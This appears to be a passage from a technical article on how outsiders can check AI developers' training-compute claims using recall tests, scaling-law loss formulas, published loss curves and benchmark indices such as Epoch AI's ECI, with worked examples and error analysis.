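Pine AI's repository lists a document on how easily an operator can game the estimate, and a second version of the method intended to resist this. The second version gives an interval to allow for refusals and keeps some questions hidden. Hiding questions would stop developers from training on the exact answers, but would not reveal what a model refuses to say.

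### How often the model saw the fact

Two models of the same size can recall different amounts because one of them saw the relevant facts more often. Smith and colleagues measured this by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated checker compared each reference with library databases and scored its title, authors, year and other details, and another model judged its relevance. For 16 models that use every parameter for every token, they fitted

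quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a rough stand-in for how often it appears in training data. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.81 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.35 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

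The two coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in a topic's coverage improves recall as much as multiplying the parameters by 10^(0.46/1.48), or about 2. If a developer's training data covered the tested topics ten times as thoroughly as its competitors' data did, an estimate based on recall would make its model look about twice as large as it was.

Size explained 42% of the variance in individual results, and topic coverage another 18%. Some of the rest comes from differences in training. Smith and colleagues found gaps in quality of up to 0.23 between models with the same number of parameters. A gap of 0.23 is equivalent to a fourfold difference in size where their curve is steepest, and to a larger difference elsewhere.

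Li's results support this. Among computer scientists with similar citation counts, models recognized 45% of those with distinctive names and 23% of those with common East Asian surnames. The models nearly always recognized people connected with very popular software. These differences cause little error in size estimates when every developer trains on much the same web pages. But if a developer replaced much of that text with code, mathematics or synthetic exercises, its model would probably look smaller than it is.

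Smith and colleagues also found that total parameters predict recall well for mixture-of-experts models. But in their tests these models recalled less than the curve for ordinary models predicts at the same total size, while Li found that they recalled slightly more. Many closed models probably use experts, so it is unclear whether any correction to sizes estimated from their recall should be upward or downward.

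### Texts that every model has seen

One way to reduce the effect of different training data is to test texts that practically every developer's data contains. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used 37 of them, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The method shows a model between 4 and 24 tokens from a random place in a text and asks for the next word. Larger models get more of these right because they have memorized more of the text. Nikolić combined the accuracies for all the texts and lengths into a single index z, and fitted

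N = 41.2 × e^(0.62 × z)

to 19 open models that use every parameter for every token, with N in billions.

When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of 2 of the true size. This looks much better than Li's result, but the set is small and includes closely related models. For example, two are versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so leaving one out still leaves the other in the calibration data. The error could easily be larger for an unrelated model.

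For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić gives only a lower bound on total size. The bound is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest ordinary model that the target clearly outperforms, whichever is larger. For 16 open models, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the listed size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, got a bound of only 111 billion.

One of the 16 lower bounds was probably invalid, although Nikolić reports that all of them were valid. The paper lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22 billion. But the model's experts share their attention layers, and Mixtral 8x22B, which it was built from, has 141 billion parameters. The bound of 151 billion is therefore about 7% too high.

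The lower bounds on the size of closed models are mostly too loose to be very informative. Nikolić puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 433 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 at 111 billion or more. Direct comparison cannot give a bound above 405 billion, because the largest reference model is that size. The method also requires the provider to let users turn reasoning off, and it assumes that developers have not deliberately suppressed memorized text.

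Li's formula gives about 390 billion parameters for GPT-4o, with a 90% interval from 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Erdil estimated 200 billion from the model's speed and price. Both estimates are compatible with Nikolić's bound.

The two recall tests agree much less on gpt-3.5-turbo. Li's formula gives about 245 billion parameters and Nikolić's gives 17 billion, before halving. Both could be roughly right if the model had many experts, since Nikolić's formula usually underestimates the size of such models. Otherwise, at least one is wrong by a large factor.

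### From total size to training compute

Even a perfect recall test would leave training compute uncertain, because recall mainly tracks total parameters, while N in the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D is the number of active parameters. A model as large as V4-Pro that used all its parameters for every token would need about 33 times as much compute to train on the same number of tokens, but might recall a similar number of facts.

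Open mixture-of-experts models give a rough idea of the share of parameters a closed model is likely to activate, but the share varies a lot. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 activates 47 billion of its 300 billion parameters, or 16%, compared with V4-Pro's 3%. A guess of 7% would be within a factor of about 2.3 of both. A closed model may fall outside that range. A developer could also add experts to store more facts without using much more compute, which would make the share even smaller.

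Suppose an outsider accepts Li's revised estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and assumes that 7% are active, which gives about 330 billion. With 18 trillion training tokens, the guess based on other developers' habits, pretraining would take

6 × (330 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The total size is uncertain by a factor of 3.2, the active share by 2.3 and the number of training tokens by 2. If these errors are independent and each factor describes a 90% range, they combine to a factor of about 4.9. The estimate then runs from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too wide to show whether GPT-5.5 was above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Learning the exact total size would reduce the factor only to about 3.0. An outsider would also need the active share, and might be able to estimate it from the model's width and depth if a method like NightVision could measure them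 accurately enough on a commercial service.

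## Does the model's held-out loss fit the claimed parameters and tokens?

Recall, speed and price give clues to a model's size, but not to how many tokens its developer trained it on. Held-out loss can help, because it falls as size or training tokens increase. An outsider who knows the size and has a formula relating loss to size and tokens can measure the loss and solve for the number of tokens.

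### The loss formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula in 2022. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several plausible words comes next. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training data.

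In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the five constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading each model's loss to within about 0.01 from the color of its dot. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula to the other 240 runs.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
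| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The constants differ because the 2022 fitting software stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The refitted constants are more reliable. They imply that a developer gets the lowest loss for its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter, while the 2022 constants imply about 70. The lower figure agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods and with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained based on those results.

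### Predicting the loss and solving for tokens

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting N = 70 × 10⁹ and D = 1.4 × 10¹² into the formula gives

2022 constants: 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921

Refit: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

To work backward from a measured loss, an outsider rearranges the formula:

D = (B / (L − E − A / N^α))^(1/β).

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has a measured loss of 1.95. The refit gives 4.0 trillion tokens, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D. The 2022 constants give 0.73 trillion tokens, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimates differ more than fivefold, although both sets of constants describe the same experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the difference in fit is hard to see on a plot once the 2022 constants are unrounded.

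Without the size, the loss leaves a whole curve of possibilities. The refit predicts a loss of 1.974 for each of these pairs:

| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.2 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 35 | 3.6 | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 70 | 1.4 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 140 | 0.79 | 6.6 × 10²³ |
| 280 | 0.54 | 9.1 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

A model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of data. Near the bottom of the curve, compute barely depends on size, so an outsider who mistook a 70-billion-parameter model for a 140-billion-parameter one would overestimate compute by only 13%. Compute rises steeply for smaller models trained on much more data, which many developers now make because they are cheaper to run. To estimate compute for these models, an outsider needs to know their size much more accurately.

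The lowest compute on the curve, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, is the least that Hoffmann's team would have needed to reach a loss of 1.974 with their training methods. If a developer reported that loss with only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, either the compute figure would be too low or the developer would have trained more efficiently than Hoffmann's team. The loss alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, and the second is hard to dismiss given the 50-fold saving that Magic reports over V4-Pro.

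### Why small errors in loss become large errors in compute

If the model's size is known, the compute estimate is off by the same factor as the token estimate. The table shows this error for a model with Chinchilla's size and token count.

| Error in the measured loss | Inferred compute, 2022 constants | Inferred compute, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 too low | 1.29 times the true value | 1.48 times |
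| 0.01 too high | 0.79 times | 0.71 times |
| 0.05 too low | 4.6 times | 20 times |
| 0.05 too high | 0.35 times | 0.25 times |

A small error in the loss becomes a large error in the token estimate, D, mainly because most of the loss doesn't depend on the number of training tokens. With the 2022 constants, the data term is 0.142 out of 1.921, so an error of 0.01 is half a percent of the loss but 7% of the data term. Solving for D raises the data term to the power of 1/β, about 3.5, which turns the 7% error into an error of 21 to 29% in D. The refit has a smaller exponent, about 2.7, but its data term is about half as large, so its estimate of D is more sensitive to errors in the loss.

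The errors are larger for models trained well past 20 tokens per parameter. Apertus 70B reportedly has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, for which the refit gives a data term of only 0.032. Measuring the loss 0.01 too low would make the token estimate 2.8 times the true figure. Measuring it more than 0.032 too low would leave the equation with no solution, because even unlimited data would not bring the predicted loss down that far.

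The imaginary false claim that Apertus used 10²⁴ FLOP would imply 2.4 trillion training tokens. The refit predicts a loss of 1.960 for that many tokens and 1.930 for 15 trillion, so an outsider would have to predict the loss to well within 0.03 to expose a claim that understates compute sixfold.

The constants are not known precisely. The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03, and raising E by that much while keeping the other constants the same would quadruple the token estimate for Chinchilla. The actual uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because errors in the fitted constants are correlated and tend to partly cancel, at least for models like those in the experiments. Even rounding changes the estimate. The main text of the 2022 paper rounds α to 0.34, β to 0.28 and E to 1.69, and with these values a loss of 1.921 implies 2.0 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

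Extrapolation adds further error. Chinchilla has over four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, and V4-Pro's reported 33 trillion tokens are 66 times the experiments' maximum. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well such formulas predict runs outside the range used to fit them. On one collection of runs, Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5% of the variance in loss, but its error was about three times as large for the most distant predictions as for interpolated ones. The paper's alternative formula nearly halved the interpolation error but reduced the error on the most distant predictions by only 6%. A formula that closely fits small models may therefore still predict a frontier model's loss poorly. Quite different statistical models can also fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the "Rashomon effect". *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this effect in scaling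 laws.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its guidance on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens held up. This result is less relevant to checking a compute claim, which involves a much stricter requirement: knowing the absolute level of the loss to within a few hundredths.

### Using the base model

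The formula applies only to the base model, the version from the end of pretraining, because later training usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. If post-training raised the loss of a model like Chinchilla by 0.1, an outsider using the refit would infer 0.14 trillion tokens, a tenth of the true number.

This error would help a developer who wanted its compute to look smaller. The developer could release only the post-trained version, or it could deliberately make the model overconfident, for example by doubling every number in the output matrix. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, but its loss on held-out text would rise. An outsider with the weights could undo this by trying different scales and keeping the one that gave the lowest loss. Undoing ordinary fine-tuning would be much harder, since the outsider doesn't know what the probabilities were before.

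Even a perfect measurement of the base model would account for only part of the training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. Two models with the same base would have the same pretraining loss even if one developer then used ten times as much compute for RL as the other.

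### Choosing the text

If the test text was in the training data, the model may have memorized some of it, which would lower the loss and inflate the token estimate. For example, if a model like Chinchilla predicted 1% of the test tokens perfectly from memory, its average loss would fall by about 0.02, and the refit would give 2.3 times the true number of training tokens.

Text written after the model's training ended avoids this problem, but it may discuss events missing from the training data, which makes it harder to predict, or contain more AI-written prose, which probably makes it easier. An outsider can reduce both effects by testing other models with known token counts on the same text and comparing the losses. These models should also have finished training before the text appeared.

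The test also needs enough tokens. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the average over 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.03, as large as the effect in the Apertus example. A million tokens would reduce it to 0.003. The real error would be larger in both cases because tokens from the same document are not independent.

The kind of text used to measure loss may matter less for some purposes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied how capability changes at a given loss. He measured open base models on code, web text and a mixture of pretraining data, and found similar trends with all three. This is some evidence that models' losses on different kinds of text improve together. But errors that barely affect a trend across many models can still make a token estimate for one of them badly wrong.

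### Bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. The notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* point out that a developer can lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) just by changing the vocabulary size. Shorter tokens are individually easier to predict, but the same text contains more of them.

Suppose one tokenizer divides a million-byte text into 250,000 tokens, and a model using it has a loss of 2.0 per token. Another tokenizer divides the same text into 200,000 tokens, and its model has a loss of 2.5 per token. Both models have a total loss of 500,000, so they predict the text equally well, even though the per-token losses make the first look much better.

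Bits per byte removes this difference. An outsider adds up the loss over the whole text, divides by ln 2 to convert it to bits, and divides again by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (L × T) / (S × ln 2),

where T is the number of tokens and S the number of bytes. Both models in the example score 0.72.

Skipping this step would cause large errors even in English. The three tokenizers that Zhang and colleagues compared encode English web text at 4.4 to 4.7 bytes per token. A model with a loss of 0.60 bits per byte would have a loss of 1.83 nats per token at the low end of that range and 1.95 at the high end. That 0.12 gap is larger than the entire data term for Chinchilla under the refit. The outsider also has to convert the formula's constants to bits per byte, using the tokenizer from the experiments that produced them.

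### Fitting the formula to the right models

Bits per byte cannot correct for differences in training data. A developer that trains mostly on code will get a lower loss on code, and perhaps a higher one on novels, than another developer that used the same compute. For this reason, when Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they compared the models on benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text, even though the benchmark results were noisier.

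Data quality also affects how much a model gains from more tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study that found it best to use fewer tokens per parameter when the data was better. So an outsider who wants reliable constants has to train a series of small models on the developer's own data, using the developer's methods, and measure them all on the same text. Outsiders can do this for K2-Horizon, whose developers published their data, but not for most frontier models.

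Using a developer's smaller published models would be cheaper, but fitting the formula's five constants takes at least five models, which must vary in both parameter count and token count. If all of them trained on the same number of tokens, the term B / D^β would be the same for each. The outsider then couldn't separate it from E or learn how loss depends on tokens, which the check requires. The outsider would also have to rely on the developer under suspicion for the smaller models' token counts.

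Mixture-of-experts models need their own formula, because Hoffmann's experiments used models in which every parameter processes every token. For V4-Pro, the refit gives a size term of 0.092 if N is the 49 billion active parameters, or 0.027 if it is the total of 1.6 trillion. The right value is probably in between, since adding experts lowers the loss, but not by as much as enlarging the whole model would. The two values differ by nearly three times the data term for 33 trillion tokens (0.024), so the choice of N would obscure any evidence about the number of tokens.

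### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity as a common measure for shared safety standards. As a first step, he published the base-model losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's codebase.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and the later model about 47%. OpenAI also noted that long reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so test-time compute cannot distort this measure.

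All of these losses are far below E, the lowest loss a model of any size could reach under either version of Hoffmann's formula. They can be this low because code is more predictable than ordinary prose and OpenAI uses a different tokenizer. As a result, nobody can get a token count by putting OpenAI's numbers into the 2022 or 2024 formula.

The chart also has no compute figures. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for a version that plotted loss against training FLOP rather than date. Without one, estimating compute from the curve requires guessing the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. Suppose that, as in the refit, the loss above this floor is proportional to compute to the power of −0.178 when a developer chooses model size and tokens well. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then mean about 5 times as much effective compute if the floor were 0.3, 13 times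 if it were 0.5, and 41 times if it were 0.6. Effective compute includes gains from better training methods as well as more operations, so OpenAI's actual training compute could have grown by much less than any of these.

### The faster fall since early 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of about 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

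The slower trend is not very steady. A fall of 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 totals 0.07 to 0.09, about as much as the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss similar to GPT-5.5's. The earlier slope, and therefore the size of the acceleration, depends heavily on how a fit treats a few models.

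Part of the flat stretch could be an artifact of OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the published losses may not correct for. If the newer tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would offset about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Tokenization could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

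The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. Changes in training data are another possible cause. If OpenAI's newer models trained on more code in the style of its own codebase, their loss would fall faster on the test than on other text, even if none of the test files were in the training data.

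In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation of the acceleration, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity in quick succession. The bend in the curve coincides with a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely right, but argues that METR should have included it as the default.

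OpenAI catching up on scale would explain the loss curve's flat stretch followed by a steep fall at least as well as a lasting change in the pace of research would. The curve is compatible with both explanations, but they imply different amounts of compute. If OpenAI was catching up on scale, the falling loss reflects a large increase in training compute, whereas if better algorithms or data were responsible, compute may have grown much less.

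METR also found no matching acceleration in two indexes that combine scores from many benchmarks, Epoch AI's and its own. In a research note of December 5, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which can raise benchmark scores without much change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, although their pretraining losses are roughly equal.

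### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than in OpenAI's data, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This somewhat supports the view that OpenAI was catching up, since an industry-wide leap in training methods would probably have changed both trends in a similar way.

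The levels of the two curves aren't comparable, because the companies measured loss on different datasets. If one company's model had a loss of 0.8 and the other's 0.9, the lower loss might only reflect more repetitive test text or a tokenizer that splits text into shorter pieces. Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove the effect of the tokenizer but not the effect of the text. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, since the same improvement in a model can lower its loss by different amounts on different texts.

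A better test would have developers measure their base models on the same recent text, which none of the models had trained on, and publish the results in bits per byte along with the size, token count and compute of several older models. Outsiders who trusted the measurements could then check whether a new model's claimed compute fitted its developer's own past results.

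## Are the model's benchmark scores plausible for the claimed compute?

Most developers do not publish their models' loss, but anyone who can send questions to a model can run a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an outsider can compare the claimed compute with the compute used to train other models with similar scores.

### One benchmark

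A plot of accuracy on one benchmark against the logarithm of training compute usually has an S shape. Weak models all score close to guessing, strong models all score close to 100%, and accuracy rises fairly steadily in between. A common formula for the curve is

score = σ(a + b × log₁₀ C),

where C is training compute, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the constants a and b come from a fit to models of known compute. Solving for compute gives

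log₁₀ C = (ln(score / (1 − score)) − a) / b.

Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do hardly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The gain on MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, is about 17 points, but models scatter much more widely around the trend.

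At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 5 points higher than expected, for whatever reason, appears to have used 2.6 times as much. The hypothetical false claim that Apertus 70B used 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of the actual 6.74 × 10²⁴, would lower its expected GPQA score by only about 10 points. Differences in training methods could hide a gap of that size. Denain found that recent models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones with the same training compute on both benchmarks.

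### A few abilities behind many scores

Using many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one of them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together explained about 97%.

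The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes from the same developer, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within a family, the first combination S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν.

The line explained over 90% of the variance in each family that had a consistent training recipe. But θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute than others. To infer compute from S, an outsider has to know both constants:

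log C = (S − ν) / θ.

Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict difficult abilities from simple benchmark scores. This works across families without compute figures, even for closed models such as GPT-4, so they did not need to solve this equation. Checking a compute claim does require θ and ν, and two models of known compute from the same family would be enough to calculate them. For a closed family, though, those compute figures would come from the developer whose claim is in question.

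### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan and colleagues needed nearly complete scores for every model. Many models have no benchmarks in common, because developers drop old benchmarks once they become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks together:

score = σ(α × (ability − difficulty)).

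A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

The fit uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two. The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to bring the predicted scores close to the real ones. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the fit keeps the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0. It also keeps WinoGrande's slope at 1, which fixes the size of the units.

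On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit explains 71% of the variance on average.

No information about compute enters this calculation. Ho and colleagues add compute in a second step, with the formula

ability = k × ln C + q,

where q is higher for more efficient training methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. If two models have equally efficient training, the ratio of their compute is

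C₂ / C₁ = exp((ability₂ − ability₁) / k).

The choice of k makes a large difference:

| Gap in ability | Compute ratio with k = 0.20 (Llama 2) | With k = 0.168 (average) | With k = 0.12 (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.17 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.49 (GPT-4 to GPT-4.5) | 12 | 18 | 59 |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only about 3 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The formula gives 12 to 59 times because it treats the whole capability gap as the result of more compute, but training methods also improved in the two years between the models.

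Epoch AI publishes regularly updated estimates of these abilities as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Before fitting the index, Epoch AI adjusts the benchmark scores for guessing and faulty questions, according to its *Included benchmarks*. On a test with four options per question, for example, a score of 25% becomes 0. The first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, had errors in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers, so a score of 57% becomes 100%. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest.

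In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, mainly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, as Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The formula for the expected score is the same, but the new fit produces a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope, and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines a model's ECI as the average of its plausible values and adds a 90% interval. Only models with at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% qualify.

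On the 2025 scale, GPT-5 scores 0.84 higher than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 higher than the October version. Those gaps correspond to 20 points on the ECI, so a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 to 11 points at the average k. This conversion is approximate because the Bayesian fit may have stretched parts of the scale.

The index measures ability much more precisely than anyone can convert ability into compute. Before the revision, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Using either end of that interval would change a compute estimate by a factor of at most about 1.5, but using the Llama 3.1 value of k instead of the Llama 2 value changes the estimated compute ratio between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 by a factor of 5.

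### Epoch AI's estimates for undisclosed models

For an analysis that used data from January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 11 important models from their benchmark scores. The developers of these models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had not disclosed the compute they used.

Epoch AI fitted a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark, using models of known compute. It kept only models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family, since the models with undisclosed compute were probably efficient too. It then read a compute estimate off the curve for each of a model's scores and took the median. This gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

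To test the method, Epoch AI left out models of known compute and estimated them from the rest:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
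| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Whole Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. This is based on only seven tests of six models, and the result depends on which related models remain in the calibration data. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the smaller models in its family included and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without them.

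With a factor of 5 in each direction, GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵ becomes a range from 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Claims of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would both pass this check, but a claim of 3 × 10²⁴ would fail.

GPT-4o's size provides another check on the compute estimate. If Erdil's figure of 200 billion parameters is right and GPT-4o uses all of them for every token, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train it on about 32 trillion tokens, which is at the high end of what developers of open models have reported. If GPT-4o uses only a quarter of its parameters for each token, the same compute would be enough for about 127 trillion tokens, which seems too many for a model released in May 2024. So either GPT-4o uses most of its parameters for each token, or it is larger than Erdil estimated, or the compute estimate is too high.

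Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI used a similar statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate that model's training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so a vague remark about cost can be at least as informative about compute as a full set of benchmark scores.

Epoch AI calls the 11 estimates more speculative than most of its others and kept them out of its main dataset. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also reflect the compute they use when answering. It left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than the others, and better training methods would have made its compute look too high. Epoch AI also warns against using such estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since that would be circular. Checking a claim against a curve that includes them would be circular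 too.

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to override a developer's compute claim for Inflection-2.5, a model from Inflection AI. Inflection said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed the earlier Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that the better model had used at least as much compute and entered 10²⁵ for both, which put Inflection-2.5 in its list of models at or above that level. The assumption is questionable, because a company can train a better model with less compute by improving its methods. The lower figure wasn't reliable either, since it depended on a rough estimate for GPT-4.

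### Scores near the ceiling

A score is most informative near the middle of the S-shaped curve. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with the private questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier. In its simple model, a score of 50% would put a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4.

The difference comes from the slope of the curve, which is α × score × (1 − score). The slope is 0.25α at a score of 50% but only 0.0475α at 95%, so the same error in the score causes 5.3 times as much error in the estimated ability at 95% as at 50%. If the post's margins are standard deviations, and tenfold compute adds 9 to 11 points, the 90% range for compute is a factor of about 1.3 at a score of 50% and 4 to 5 at 95%. These ranges account only for noise in the score, not for differences in training efficiency.

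The post assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, though it notes that they vary less near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI's Bayesian fit accounts for this by making the standard deviation proportional to √(score × (1 − score)). The error in estimated ability is then only 2.3 times as large at a score of 95% as at 50%.

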